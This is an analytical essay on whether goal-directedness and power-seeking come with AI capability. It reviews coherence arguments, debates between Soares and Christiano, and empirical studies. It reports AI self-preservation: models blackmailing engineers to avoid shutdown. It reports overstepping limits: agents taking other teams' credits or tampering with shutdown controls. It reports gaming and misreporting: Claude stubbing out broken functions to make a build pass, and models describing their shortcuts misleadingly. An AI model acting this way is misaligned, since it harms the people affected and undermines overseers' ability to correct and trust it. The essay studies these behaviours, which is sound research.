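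Networks are commonly thought to learn a general method of adding because it is more compact than a list of answers, and Wentworth thinks general-purpose search would appear for the same reason. Wentworth adds that a network trained as a whole can still develop separate parts, just as organisms have hearts and livers even though evolution selects whole organisms.

Wentworth also concedes that the argument can't yet be made formal, because nobody understands search or the biases of training well enough. In 2024, Wentworth was skeptical that general search was the compact solution for the network designs of the time, and judged the case against goal realism to be mostly true of language models and false of people.

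### Testing the hospital planner

Belrose and Pope use their hospital planner to argue that even when a system has an explicit inner objective, the system as a whole needn't pursue it. The planner takes $N$ proposals from a language model and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to bring a lawsuit. Belrose and Pope say that rating acts more like evidence that shifts the language model's existing tendencies than like the system's true goal.

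Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is to clean the operating room forever, and that the second network gives this plan the best score. When $N$ is 1, the scores have no effect. With 10 proposals, the hospital ends up cleaning forever about 1 percent of the time. With 1,000 it does so about 63 percent of the time, and with 10,000 almost always. The inner objective is the same in every case, so knowing only the objective isn't enough to predict what the hospital would do.

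However, the inner objective was to get a low score from this network, not to avoid lawsuits. The system pursues that objective quite faithfully and does better at it as $N$ grows. People gave the score the wrong name, much as they had wrongly assumed that the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin.

It also matters that the second network scores a plan by how closely it resembles past plans that led to lawsuits, with lower scores being better. Belrose and Pope are probably right that such a network wouldn't give its best score to a plan for blackmailing the administrators, because replacing the blackmail with more cleaning would lower the score further. But if the system used a good world model to predict what would happen after each plan, and scored the predicted future by whether anyone sued, a plan to frighten patients into dropping their complaints could score very well, because it would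 prevent lawsuits.

Belrose and Pope expect readers to object that real inner optimizers would be more sophisticated than a single round of random sampling. They answer that any such process still uses an internal classifier's scores to select among computations. That may be so, but a classifier that scores predicted outcomes favors very different plans from one that scores wording. The hospital planner shows that a search and an explicit objective aren't enough to make a coherent agent. It is much weaker evidence about a slot with an engine, because it has hardly any engine.

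### Robots without a planner

Roboticists had a practical version of this dispute in the 1980s. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, writes that most AI researchers then thought a robot should sense the world, build a model of it, use the model to plan for a goal, and carry out the plan. This approach is close to the planner view, and it worked badly. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. If one step had an unexpected result, the robot carried on with the next step anyway. One symptom was "running researcher syndrome", in which someone has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

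Rodney Brooks's *subsumption architecture*, from 1986, controlled robots without plans. Each layer of the controller was a network of very simple machines connecting sensors to motors, and higher layers could override signals in lower ones. These robots moved quickly around the laboratory without hitting things while the planning robots were still computing. The most ambitious of them, Herbert, looked for soda cans in an office and brought them back.

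Herbert was also very unreliable, and Gat reports that there is no record of it ever completing the whole task flawlessly. Part of the trouble may have been that its layers were supposed to communicate through the world, each responding to what the others had physically done. A 1991 engineering critique quoted by Gat found that very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. The corridor agent would face the same problem in cell 1 if it couldn't sense whether it had the key.

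A small robot called Tooth did much better, though its task was easier. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and took them to a light bulb, using two processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Its higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding them. Tooth and a similar outdoor robot ran dozens of trials without failing, so a system with no planner can dependably reach a goal that takes several steps. But nobody could give Tooth a different task without rewriting its program. The programmers had the goal of getting cups to the light, and they programmed Tooth with behavior that served it.

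At least three groups then arrived at nearly the same solution. They kept a fast controller that reacted to the sensors, added a slow planner, and joined the two with a *sequencer* that chose the next behavior based on what had happened so far. Gat explains the division by what each part has to store. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores information about the past, and the planner stores predictions about the future. Planning had returned because the systems needed to take on new tasks, but in Gat's version the sequencer controlled the planner and called on it as a service.

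Animal brains may involve a similar compromise. Prescott et al., in *Layered Control Architectures*, argue that the system that produces a rat's defensive behavior resembles Brooks's design in many ways. They also describe an important exception to the layering. The basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain, have a controlling influence at several levels at once. This central influence might keep the layers from working against each other. It wouldn't require a plan, since a mechanism can select one of two actions without representing what either would lead to.

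### Goals spread over several people

In a bicycle company, the buyer may only be trying to keep steel in stock, the factory manager to meet a weekly quota, and the sales staff to earn their commission. The company may still make a profit next year, even if none of them thinks about it.

While conditions stay the same, their separate targets are enough to keep the company on course, because someone chose targets that add up to a profit. If customers switch to electric bikes, everyone but the sales staff can keep meeting their targets while the warehouse fills with unsold bicycles. To recover, the company needs someone to compare its results with its overall goal and change the targets. Even before the switch, whoever set the targets held that goal, rather than the people doing the work.

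If nobody changes the targets, the company may go bankrupt while a rival that happened to make electric bikes does well. The industry as a whole has then adapted without anyone aiming for that. Training produces goal-directed behavior through the same kind of selection, which discards individual policies just as it eliminates individual companies.

The ingredients of agency can be separated more completely than they are in a firm. An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, a way to make plans and a way to carry them out, and people regularly get these from different places. A patient in a coma supplies only the goals, as far as anyone knows them, and the doctor supplies everything else. A management consultant may supply the knowledge of the market and the plan, and leave the client to carry it out. An executor works toward the goals of someone who is dead. Similarly, in agent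 programs the goal is stored in a file, a language model does most of the planning, and ordinary software carries out the plans.

These cases count against the unity claim but not against the representation claim, since an investigator could still read the goal in a will or a file. The separation can hurt performance, though, because which facts are worth noticing depends on the goal, and a planner that gets its information secondhand may never receive the facts it needs. An executor who knew the dead person well will often do better than a stranger with the same document.

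A bundle of context-triggered habits may have no such document. It stays on target because the situations it meets now match the ones it learned in, and it need not contain anything that detects when the match fails. Carlsmith therefore expects varied environments to favor explicit reasoning about means, and narrow ones that demand speed to favor habits. Since every real system has limited resources and experience, Carlsmith thinks even somewhat superhuman AI will plausibly stay messy to some degree.

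### Sticking to a goal

A distant goal also has to last, and the philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that people manage this by forming intentions, which he distinguished from desires. Someone can want both to go to Lisbon in June and to spend June at home, but intending to go to Lisbon settles the question. The traveler then has to work out how to get there and rule out conflicting options, such as agreeing to teach in June. The traveler also tends not to reconsider the decision every morning, because people don't have time to keep reopening every question, although they should reopen one when something important changes.

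On this account, pursuing a distant goal requires some way for earlier decisions to limit later choices, but it doesn't require a complete plan. The traveler can choose a hotel later. Part of what limits the choices can be outside the person, in a calendar or a nonrefundable ticket. An agent program's task list has the same function, as long as the model keeps treating the entries as settled.

Much of people's long-term pursuit may also come from patterns they have learned socially. Most students who start looking at universities near the end of school do so because everyone around them is looking, and because that is what someone like them does at that age. They haven't compared careers and worked back to an application deadline. People who followed such patterns may have tended to succeed, and others then copied them. In that case, cultural selection would have largely connected the early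 steps to distant results, so here too the individual wouldn't have to work out the connection.

This seems plausible when a career follows its ordinary course, but less so when that course is blocked. A student whose medical school closes halfway through the degree has no standard pattern to follow, but will usually find another way to become a doctor. Perhaps people get most of their long-term goals and the usual steps from those around them, and plan for themselves when the steps stop working. Bratman's account is compatible with that, because a person can be firmly committed to a goal they picked up by imitation.

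### Money pumps

A different argument for unity is that agents whose preferences don't fit together can be made to lose money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a professor in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at \$5,000. The professor would prefer an assistant professorship at \$6,000, because it pays much more. An associate professorship at \$5,500 would be better still, because it has more prestige for only a little less money. But the professor prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges \$20 for each of these swaps. After three swaps, the professor has the original offer back and is \$60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

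A professor who knows the whole scheme in advance can escape by accepting the first swap and refusing the second. So Gustafsson changes the scheme. In terms of the same story, the dean now asks for \$20 at the start to leave the offer alone. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer a free swap to the associate post, and if the professor refuses that as well, a free swap to the assistant post. The professor reasons backward:

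1. At the last step, I would take the assistant post over the full professorship.
2. So at the middle step, I would really be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and I would take the associate one.
3. So now I am really choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus \$20. I prefer the full professorship, even at that price.

The professor therefore pays for something that was available for free, and does so because of good backward reasoning from bad preferences.

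*Coherence arguments* generalize from cases like this. According to these arguments, a sufficiently advanced agent won't throw away things it values, so its preferences must be consistent, and it must therefore behave as if it maximizes *expected utility*. That is, someone could assign a number to every outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted average.

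The words "as if" limit the conclusion to a pattern of choices. A lookup table could show that pattern, and so could the three small programs with their noticeboard. A group can also fail to show it even when every member is coherent. Suppose one director ranks three factory sites A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The board then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one, so the dean could pump it too. The board could fix this by putting one director in charge, which would be the unified solution, or by adopting a rule against reopening a vote.

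In another way the conclusion is too easy to reach. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a bottle cap, which is ideally suited to the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Even the professor could claim to value paying the dean to get a job back.

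So coherence arguments need some limit on which utility functions count. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference, which rules out the professor's excuse. Xu and Rivera consider only reward functions that rarely give any reward, which excludes a function that has to reward every twitch. Both limits are sensible, but they bring in assumptions about what a goal is like, and the conclusion that the agent has a goal then depends in large part on those assumptions.

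In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid losses. Writers on AI safety often say that theorems prove this claim, but Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them does. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility pattern exactly when they meet four conditions. It doesn't address losses or exploitation. Some of the other theorems are only about beliefs, and the one that comes closest to proving the claim assumes two of the four conditions.

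Thornley most doubts *completeness*, the condition that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still can't choose, they have a *preferential gap*, and no utility function fits their preferences.

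This person could also lose a dollar to a dealer, by swapping the egg and a dollar for the album and then the album for the egg alone. But Thornley points out that their preferences never force them to make either swap. They can avoid the loss with a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they previously turned down. Once they have given up the egg and the dollar, they won't accept the egg alone, so they keep the album. If an agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backward and has no inconsistency in its strict preferences, this policy never makes it act against those preferences.

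Gustafsson rejects escapes that rely on sticking to a plan because, on his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, which excludes an option it turned down yesterday. But that is a claim about what rationality requires, whereas Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do. A system that keeps a record of its refusals can follow the policy whether or not doing so is rational. This resembles Bratman's account of intentions, in which past decisions limit present ones, and it gives an agent some consistency over time without requiring it to rank everything on a single scale.

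A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title unfair, arguing that the same reasoning would let someone claim there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because their assumptions don't always hold in practice. Thornley replied that the title relies on earlier writers' definition of a coherence theorem, and that no theorem fits it. That seems right, given the definition. The more interesting disagreement is whether training tends to remove preferential gaps or leave them in place, which depends on facts about training that none of these theorems cover.

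## Whether goal-directedness comes with capability

Nate Soares argues from the work an agent has to do, rather than from its preferences as money-pump arguments do. In 2023, some people pointed out that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and that the two facts were more or less the same.

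### From obstacles to wants

The argument has three steps.

1. A long task means steering a large and surprising world into one particular state, and things will go wrong along the way.
2. A system therefore succeeds reliably only if it returns to the same target after each obstacle. If every obstacle sent it off toward something else, it would rarely reach the target it started with.
3. Returning to one target despite a wide range of obstacles is what Soares means by wanting it, "in the behaviorist sense".

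Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree, so a system that gets better at long tasks will show more of it. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

The third step is a definition, almost the same as the definition of goal-directed behavior. So the argument doesn't support any of the three claims in the planner view, and Soares doesn't say it does. The first two steps are claims about the world, and they seem right for tasks like running a company. One commenter accepted them for tasks where surprises keep disrupting a plan, but was less sure about design work. Someone can often finish a design before outside events can do much to disrupt it.

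Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system can do well in training without wanting what it was trained for. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible. Then humans invented birth control, which showed that they had wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, all of which used to go along with having descendants. If an AI is very good at getting around obstacles and likewise wants something other than what it was trained for, Soares expects it to treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

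### Plans too large to write in advance

In an earlier discussion, Soares had argued that for many tasks a system could not avoid all this by writing out a complete plan for people to follow, because no such plan could exist. It would have to include a response to everything that might happen. Suppose a research project involves 30 experiments, each with three possible results. A complete plan would have to cover $3^{30}$ sequences of results, or about 206 trillion, although the scientists will see only one.

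Besides its size, a complete plan has the problem that a surprising result may force scientists to rethink their concepts, and the plan's writer would have to do that rethinking in advance, even for results that never occur. Soares describes a reasoner as a way to compress the plan. A reasoner can follow a short instruction to run the experiments and think about the actual results, and that instruction covers every branch of the plan.

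He then imagines asking an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, for such a plan. It might find no plan, or run out of memory and time. It might return a plan that involves building a reasoner and running it during the project. Or it might ask to see each result as it comes in and suggest one step at a time. The first two outcomes are useless. In the other two, something has to keep reasoning while the work goes on, and Soares thinks people then have to worry about that reasoner's aims.

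He grants that the argument might not apply to some impressive tasks. A cure for cancer, for example, might come from an enormous amount of fast trial and error. Others in the discussion argued about whether a superintelligent author could write a chess book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen. Some thought the book might contain powerful new concepts that make good moves easy to see. Others thought the beginner would still calculate too slowly and blunder too often. They didn't settle the question, but even with a perfect book, the beginner would have to do some reasoning during the game to apply its principles to each new position.

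The argument works well against complete plans, which are a kind of look-up table, but it does much less to show that whatever responds to events must be a planner. The one-line corridor rule and a system that relies on cached values also respond to events as they happen. Rethinking one's concepts after a surprise is much harder with a fixed rule, so the argument is most convincing for original science and least convincing for long tasks made up of familiar parts.

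### Asking for X and asking for Y

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that being good at finding actions that serve a goal is different from having the goal. If a system can identify which action would produce the most X, and can do the same equally well for Y, it may not have either as a goal. It may just be good at working out which actions lead to which results.

One commenter answered with the argument about oversized plans, since good advice in a messy world has to come from a reasoner that keeps running. Another pointed out that people can ask again whenever something happens. It is hard to see why asking repeatedly should give the system a goal if asking once doesn't.

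The same commenter described how training might keep a system's aims short-term. In the commenter's example, an AI works on a six-month project, and every hour a person rates its recent actions by how promising they look for the project. The AI would probably learn to take actions the rater approves of, which may not be the ones that lead to the best result after six months. Nobody knows how much worse it would perform than an AI trained on the results of six-month projects, but training on those results would be extremely expensive.

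Companies already work a little like this, with managers who think about next year directing employees who think about today. A commenter replied that the employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who in turn want to satisfy theirs. That is true, but those wants are much narrower than wanting the company to succeed, and a manager can redirect them by assigning different work.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended Soares by arguing that a want set by a prompt is still a want. He thought the language models of 2023 already wanted things to some extent when people prompted them well and put them in an agent program. Soares had claimed only that ability goes with wanting, without saying that the wanting must be hidden and uncontrollable. Kokotajlo treated whether people can see and control an AI's wants as a separate question to take up next.

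Christiano was willing to use "want" that way, but thought that wanting in this sense proved very little. If a model wants whatever its prompt tells it to pursue, an operator can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people can't control or test for, and Christiano thought moving from one sense to the other was a sleight of hand. He would have preferred a post that just showed AI agents achieving goals and warned that this gets scarier as they become more competent, because their goals might conflict with ours. Kokotajlo answered that this was almost exactly what he had been telling people.

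So much of the dispute, though not all, was over a word. Christiano doubted that task length was the key factor. He expected a system that earns high reward in many situations to end up wanting reward, or something that regularly comes with it, and he expected this tendency to grow with general competence. The commenter who proposed the hourly ratings also conceded that people understood the agents of 2023 because people had written the prompts and software that directed them, and that this advantage could disappear if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning.

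The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later reviewed the post and reduced it to the observation that language models don't try hard to pursue distant goals by themselves. In his summary, people who worry about AI are glad of this, while investors who want an AI that can found a company complain about it and pay engineers to fix it. People who worry about AI will lose this reassurance if the engineers succeed.

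Byrnes considered this important but not at all new, and voted against including the post in a collection of the year's best. He also listed three ways in which an AI that handles long tasks might in principle still be safe. It could want to act with integrity strongly enough to override its other wants. It could want things in a way that doesn't make betrayal look attractive in new situations. Or people could stay involved and not build AIs that pursue distant goals on their own. In all three cases, Soares's three steps could hold without the AI's wants leading to disaster.

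### Three meanings of "emergent"

People often say that goal-directedness "emerges" as AI gets more capable, and they can mean any of three things:

- *Entailed by capability*: no system could have the ability without being goal-directed.
- *Favored by training*: training a system for the ability tends to make it goal-directed, although it could have learned some other solution.
- *Supplied from outside*: people make the system goal-directed by giving it prompts, tools and software that keep it working toward a goal.

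Soares's three steps more or less establish that completing a task with plenty of surprises entails goal-directedness, but only in whatever did the whole task. If a model solved part of the problem and its operator corrected it each time it strayed, the argument shows only that the model and the operator together were goal-directed. Christiano objects that the goal may be supplied from outside the model. His prediction about reward and Soares's second claim, about targets that differ from the trained one, are both about what training favors. Neither follows from the definition of wanting, so both need evidence.

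Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They kept the behavioral definition of wanting, and *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, restates it. But *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, adds a claim that the 2023 post avoided. It describes how evolution or training might gradually replace memorized behavior with a world model and a search for plans.

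A thermostat keeps a house warm without predicting anything. If its thermometer sticks at 67 degrees, it will run the heater forever. Digger wasps drag a cricket to their burrow, leave it at the entrance and go in to inspect. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, one wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and repeated this about forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight inside.

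Beavers probably behave more flexibly. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that a beaver can treat a leak as something to stop by any means that works, and can look for different twigs if the first ones are rotten.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that each small increase in flexibility is useful. A mouse's brain uses more energy than a spider's, so mice would have kept spider-sized brains if extra flexibility were useless until it reached the human level. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that training by small steps could miss a good planner. But the argument relies on animals, and they acknowledge that they aren't experts on beavers and can't read a wasp's neurons. The Sokoban networks are better evidence that training can reach planning by small steps, but only in a game that rewards planning.

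The book's supplement is more cautious about which tasks require drive. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* says that good intuitions about drugs might be enough to cure Alzheimer's disease, that they are less likely to be enough for cancer, and that curing aging would probably take an AI that is dogged and strategic. It also cites an incident in which OpenAI's model o1 was unusually persistent in a computer security exercise, although it had been trained to solve puzzles generally. This suggests that persistence learned on some tasks can carry over to others. But the exercise gave o1 its goal, so the incident provides little evidence about where an AI's goals would come from.

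The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejected the book's approach in *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025). He wrote that a computer follows simple instructions, and that our inability to understand a complicated program isn't evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, this is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". He worries more about how people will use AI than about what it might want.

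Yudkowsky and Soares could accept almost all of that. They are predicting a property of training, and a chess program beats its opponent whether or not it has desires. Commenters also asked Fortnow whether human brains do anything other than compute. His better point is that the book first says we can reason about AI as though it had wants, then treats it as having preferences and acting in its own interest. A system can behave as if it wants to finish a task without behaving as if it wants to survive.

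### Useful for almost any goal

The usual reason to expect a desire for survival is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate steps useful. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to own every rare stamp are both more likely to succeed if they have money and stay alive.

In *P₂B*, Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar tried to reduce all such steps to one: "make there be more and/or better planning towards your goal." An agent that protects itself keeps a planner with its goal in existence. Gathering resources gives that planner better options later. Preventing anyone from changing its goal ensures that its future self keeps pursuing that goal.

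A commenter thought the reduction worked equally well in reverse, since better planning is also a way to use more resources. Another asked what "your goal" means for a system whose parts have different goals. A coauthor of the essay replied that a system without a goal has no convergent instrumental goals either. That seems right, but it means instrumental convergence can't show that capable systems have goals, only suggest what they will do if they have them.

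Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate. The first is that power would help to achieve many different goals. The second is that many kinds of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The third is that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad has no doubt that money would help with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish the third claim.

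This is close to the first of Byrnes's three ways out, and it is a good reason not to infer "likely" directly from "useful". It leaves open how likely an AI is to have such scruples and to act on them. Thorstad offers some evidence from a conversation with GPT-4o. He asked the model to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what it would do as an agent, and research on Anthropic's models has shown that the two can differ widely.

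### Worked out or picked up

An AI that resists being shut down may have worked out that it can't finish its task if someone turns it off. But there are at least two ways it could have learned to resist without any such reasoning.

Reward can lead an agent to pursue a useful step for its own sake. Kokotajlo and Kumar credit the researcher Richard Ngo with the point that survival, power and learning are useful in so many environments that training may produce agents that value them as final goals. In a small example, an agent learned to open chests with keys. Thorstad says it began to value the keys as well as the chests, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The agent didn't need to derive the value of a key from another goal.

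Language models can also imitate the human writing they learn from, which includes many stories in which an AI fights to stay switched on. In experiments with fictional scenarios in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did so. They considered whether later training had mistakenly rewarded such behavior or taught something else that generalized badly, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When a model acted as an agent with tools, it fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

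Several results support this. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A different name doesn't make sabotage more useful, so a model that simply derived its actions from its goal should have behaved the same. The researchers also trained models on documents about the character they wanted Claude to have and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't written about blackmail. The improvements also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

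The stories are weaker evidence than the name. They might have worked by giving the models values that outweigh self-preservation, while leaving them able to work out that blackmail would be useful. A learned pattern can also include some derivation, because a character who blackmails an engineer in a story usually has a reason. Still, the experiments make it hard to treat blackmail in these scenarios as proof that an AI has derived self-preservation from its goal. The blackmail would be just as harmful to the engineer if the AI had picked it up from science fiction.

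If training for capability favored these tendencies, we might expect them to grow during reinforcement learning. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion weights whose developers published versions from throughout its later training. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems with checkable solutions, such as math and code. The researchers gave 16 of the published versions the same 76 tasks, on subjects such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behavior. Another AI model judged whether each response contained power-seeking or deceptive reasoning.

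| Stage of training | Responses with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating good answers | 25.0% |
| After learning preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

So reinforcement learning doesn't steadily increase this kind of reasoning, at least in this model. The largest increase between neighboring stages came before reinforcement learning started. The rates are uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of responses on average, and on 55 percent at the peak. The researchers also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned for longer, some of the decline could come from responses that ended too soon.

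A more basic limit is that the model wrote about these situations but never acted in them. Its training also rewarded solving separate problems with known answers, for which resources and survival are of little use. Training on long projects, where an interruption reduces reward, would be a much better test of what Soares and Christiano had in mind.

### Sixty-four copies and one engineer

Large engineering projects were beyond AI when Soares wrote in 2023, but no longer were by 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Sumner estimates that translating Bun's 535,496 lines of code would have taken three engineers who knew it well about a year. With Claude, the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing. Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust files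 inside the copy of Anthropic's coding agent on his computer, which confirmed that the new version was already in use.

Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours about how to translate common patterns, and had it write the results into a guide. He then ran about 50 *workflows*, programs that assign small tasks to copies of Claude in a loop. For each task, one copy wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies were working at once, most of them on a small piece, such as the errors in one part of the program. The loops ran until Bun's existing tests, with more than a million individual checks, passed on every type of computer Bun supports.

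During the project, some copies began using commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. The machine crashed several times. At one stage, about 16,000 errors prevented the computer from compiling the program, that is, translating it into a form that can run.

The copies and the loops overcame many of these obstacles without help. But when Sumner asked for everything to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which removed the errors but would have left a program that didn't work. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

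By Soares's definition, something in this project clearly wanted a working Rust version of Bun, because it kept returning to that target for 11 days. But it stayed on target mostly because of the tests, the loops and Sumner, who spent much of the time reading the output and changing the instructions. A copy of Claude that fills a program with placeholders is pursuing the goal in its instructions but has lost track of the reason for it. Short tasks also leave little time for the goal drift that affects agents with long records of their own actions.

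Sumner says that the Claude that wrote the code "wants the code to get accepted" and that the Claude that reviews it wants to find problems. Both are the same model with different instructions and information. This closely resembles Christiano's system that serves X or Y depending on which one people ask for, and it is strong evidence that people can supply goals from outside and get a long project done.

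The project doesn't show whether a model could do such work without that support. It was also unusually easy to supervise for such a long task, because Sumner chose a mechanical translation, the old program showed what each part of the new one should do, and the tests could detect most failures. Soares had written about *novel* engineering, in which nobody has a finished version to copy, so either people or the AI would have to decide what counts as progress. The project's success also doesn't show that Claude has no aims of its own, since a model with such aims might still have good reason to translate the code well.

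### Shortcuts nobody approved

To test whether agents act on aims that nobody gave them, researchers need tasks where doing so looks different from doing the assigned work. For *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko built seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent has to keep a service running on too small a budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without permission. In another, it has to finish an analysis before its machine shuts down, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls. These shortcuts involve acquiring resources and resisting interruption, the two standard examples of instrumental convergence.

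The researchers tested ten models in eight versions of every task and ran each combination three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Four of the eight versions show most clearly what made a difference:

| Rules about the shortcut | Official route | Shortcut useful? | Runs with the shortcut |
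|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Open | Yes | 4 of 210 |
| Forbidden | Blocked | Yes | 37 of 210 |
| Permitted | Open | Yes | 17 of 210 |
| Permitted | Open | No | 1 of 210 |

The last two rows come close to a devaluation test, except that the researchers made the action useless instead of making the outcome worthless. The models almost stopped using the shortcut when it no longer helped, so they weren't acquiring resources merely out of habit. This supports some role for instrumental reasoning, but it doesn't show that the models derived the shortcut from the goal. They could also have learned from human examples that people rarely take pointless shortcuts.

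Blocking the official route, which is the obstacle in Soares's argument, had the largest effect of anything the researchers varied. In most cases where a model took a shortcut, it had tried the official route first. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. But even with the official route blocked, they didn't take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, and they completed only 12 percent of the tasks, compared with almost 99 percent when the route was open. So the models were very capable of finishing the work, but they usually gave up when the only way to finish was to break a rule. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and stopped. Giving up like this looks a lot like Byrnes's first way out, in which one desire overrides another.

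When the models broke the rules, they were nearly always using unauthorized means to pursue a goal the user had given them. The researchers reviewed all 86 cases and confirmed that the model took a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 of them. In 78 of those, the model's own writing connected the shortcut to the task. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, although some models described their actions misleadingly afterward. They also note that the tasks were short, that the models may sometimes have recognized a test without saying so, and that behavior alone can't reveal a hidden goal.

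Other simulations have produced more worrying behavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which some leading models acted on their own motivations, against their instructions. The researchers were searching for such failures, and they warn that the results don't show how often these occur in ordinary use.

Those cases show that a prompt doesn't fully determine what current agents pursue, but not whether the extra motivation comes from the model or the situation. A model that objects to a particular experiment may be responding to details in it, much as the blackmailing models responded to a story. None of these studies tested for a lasting aim, which should produce the same unrequested outcome across many unrelated tasks, under different instructions and with nothing in the scenario to suggest it.
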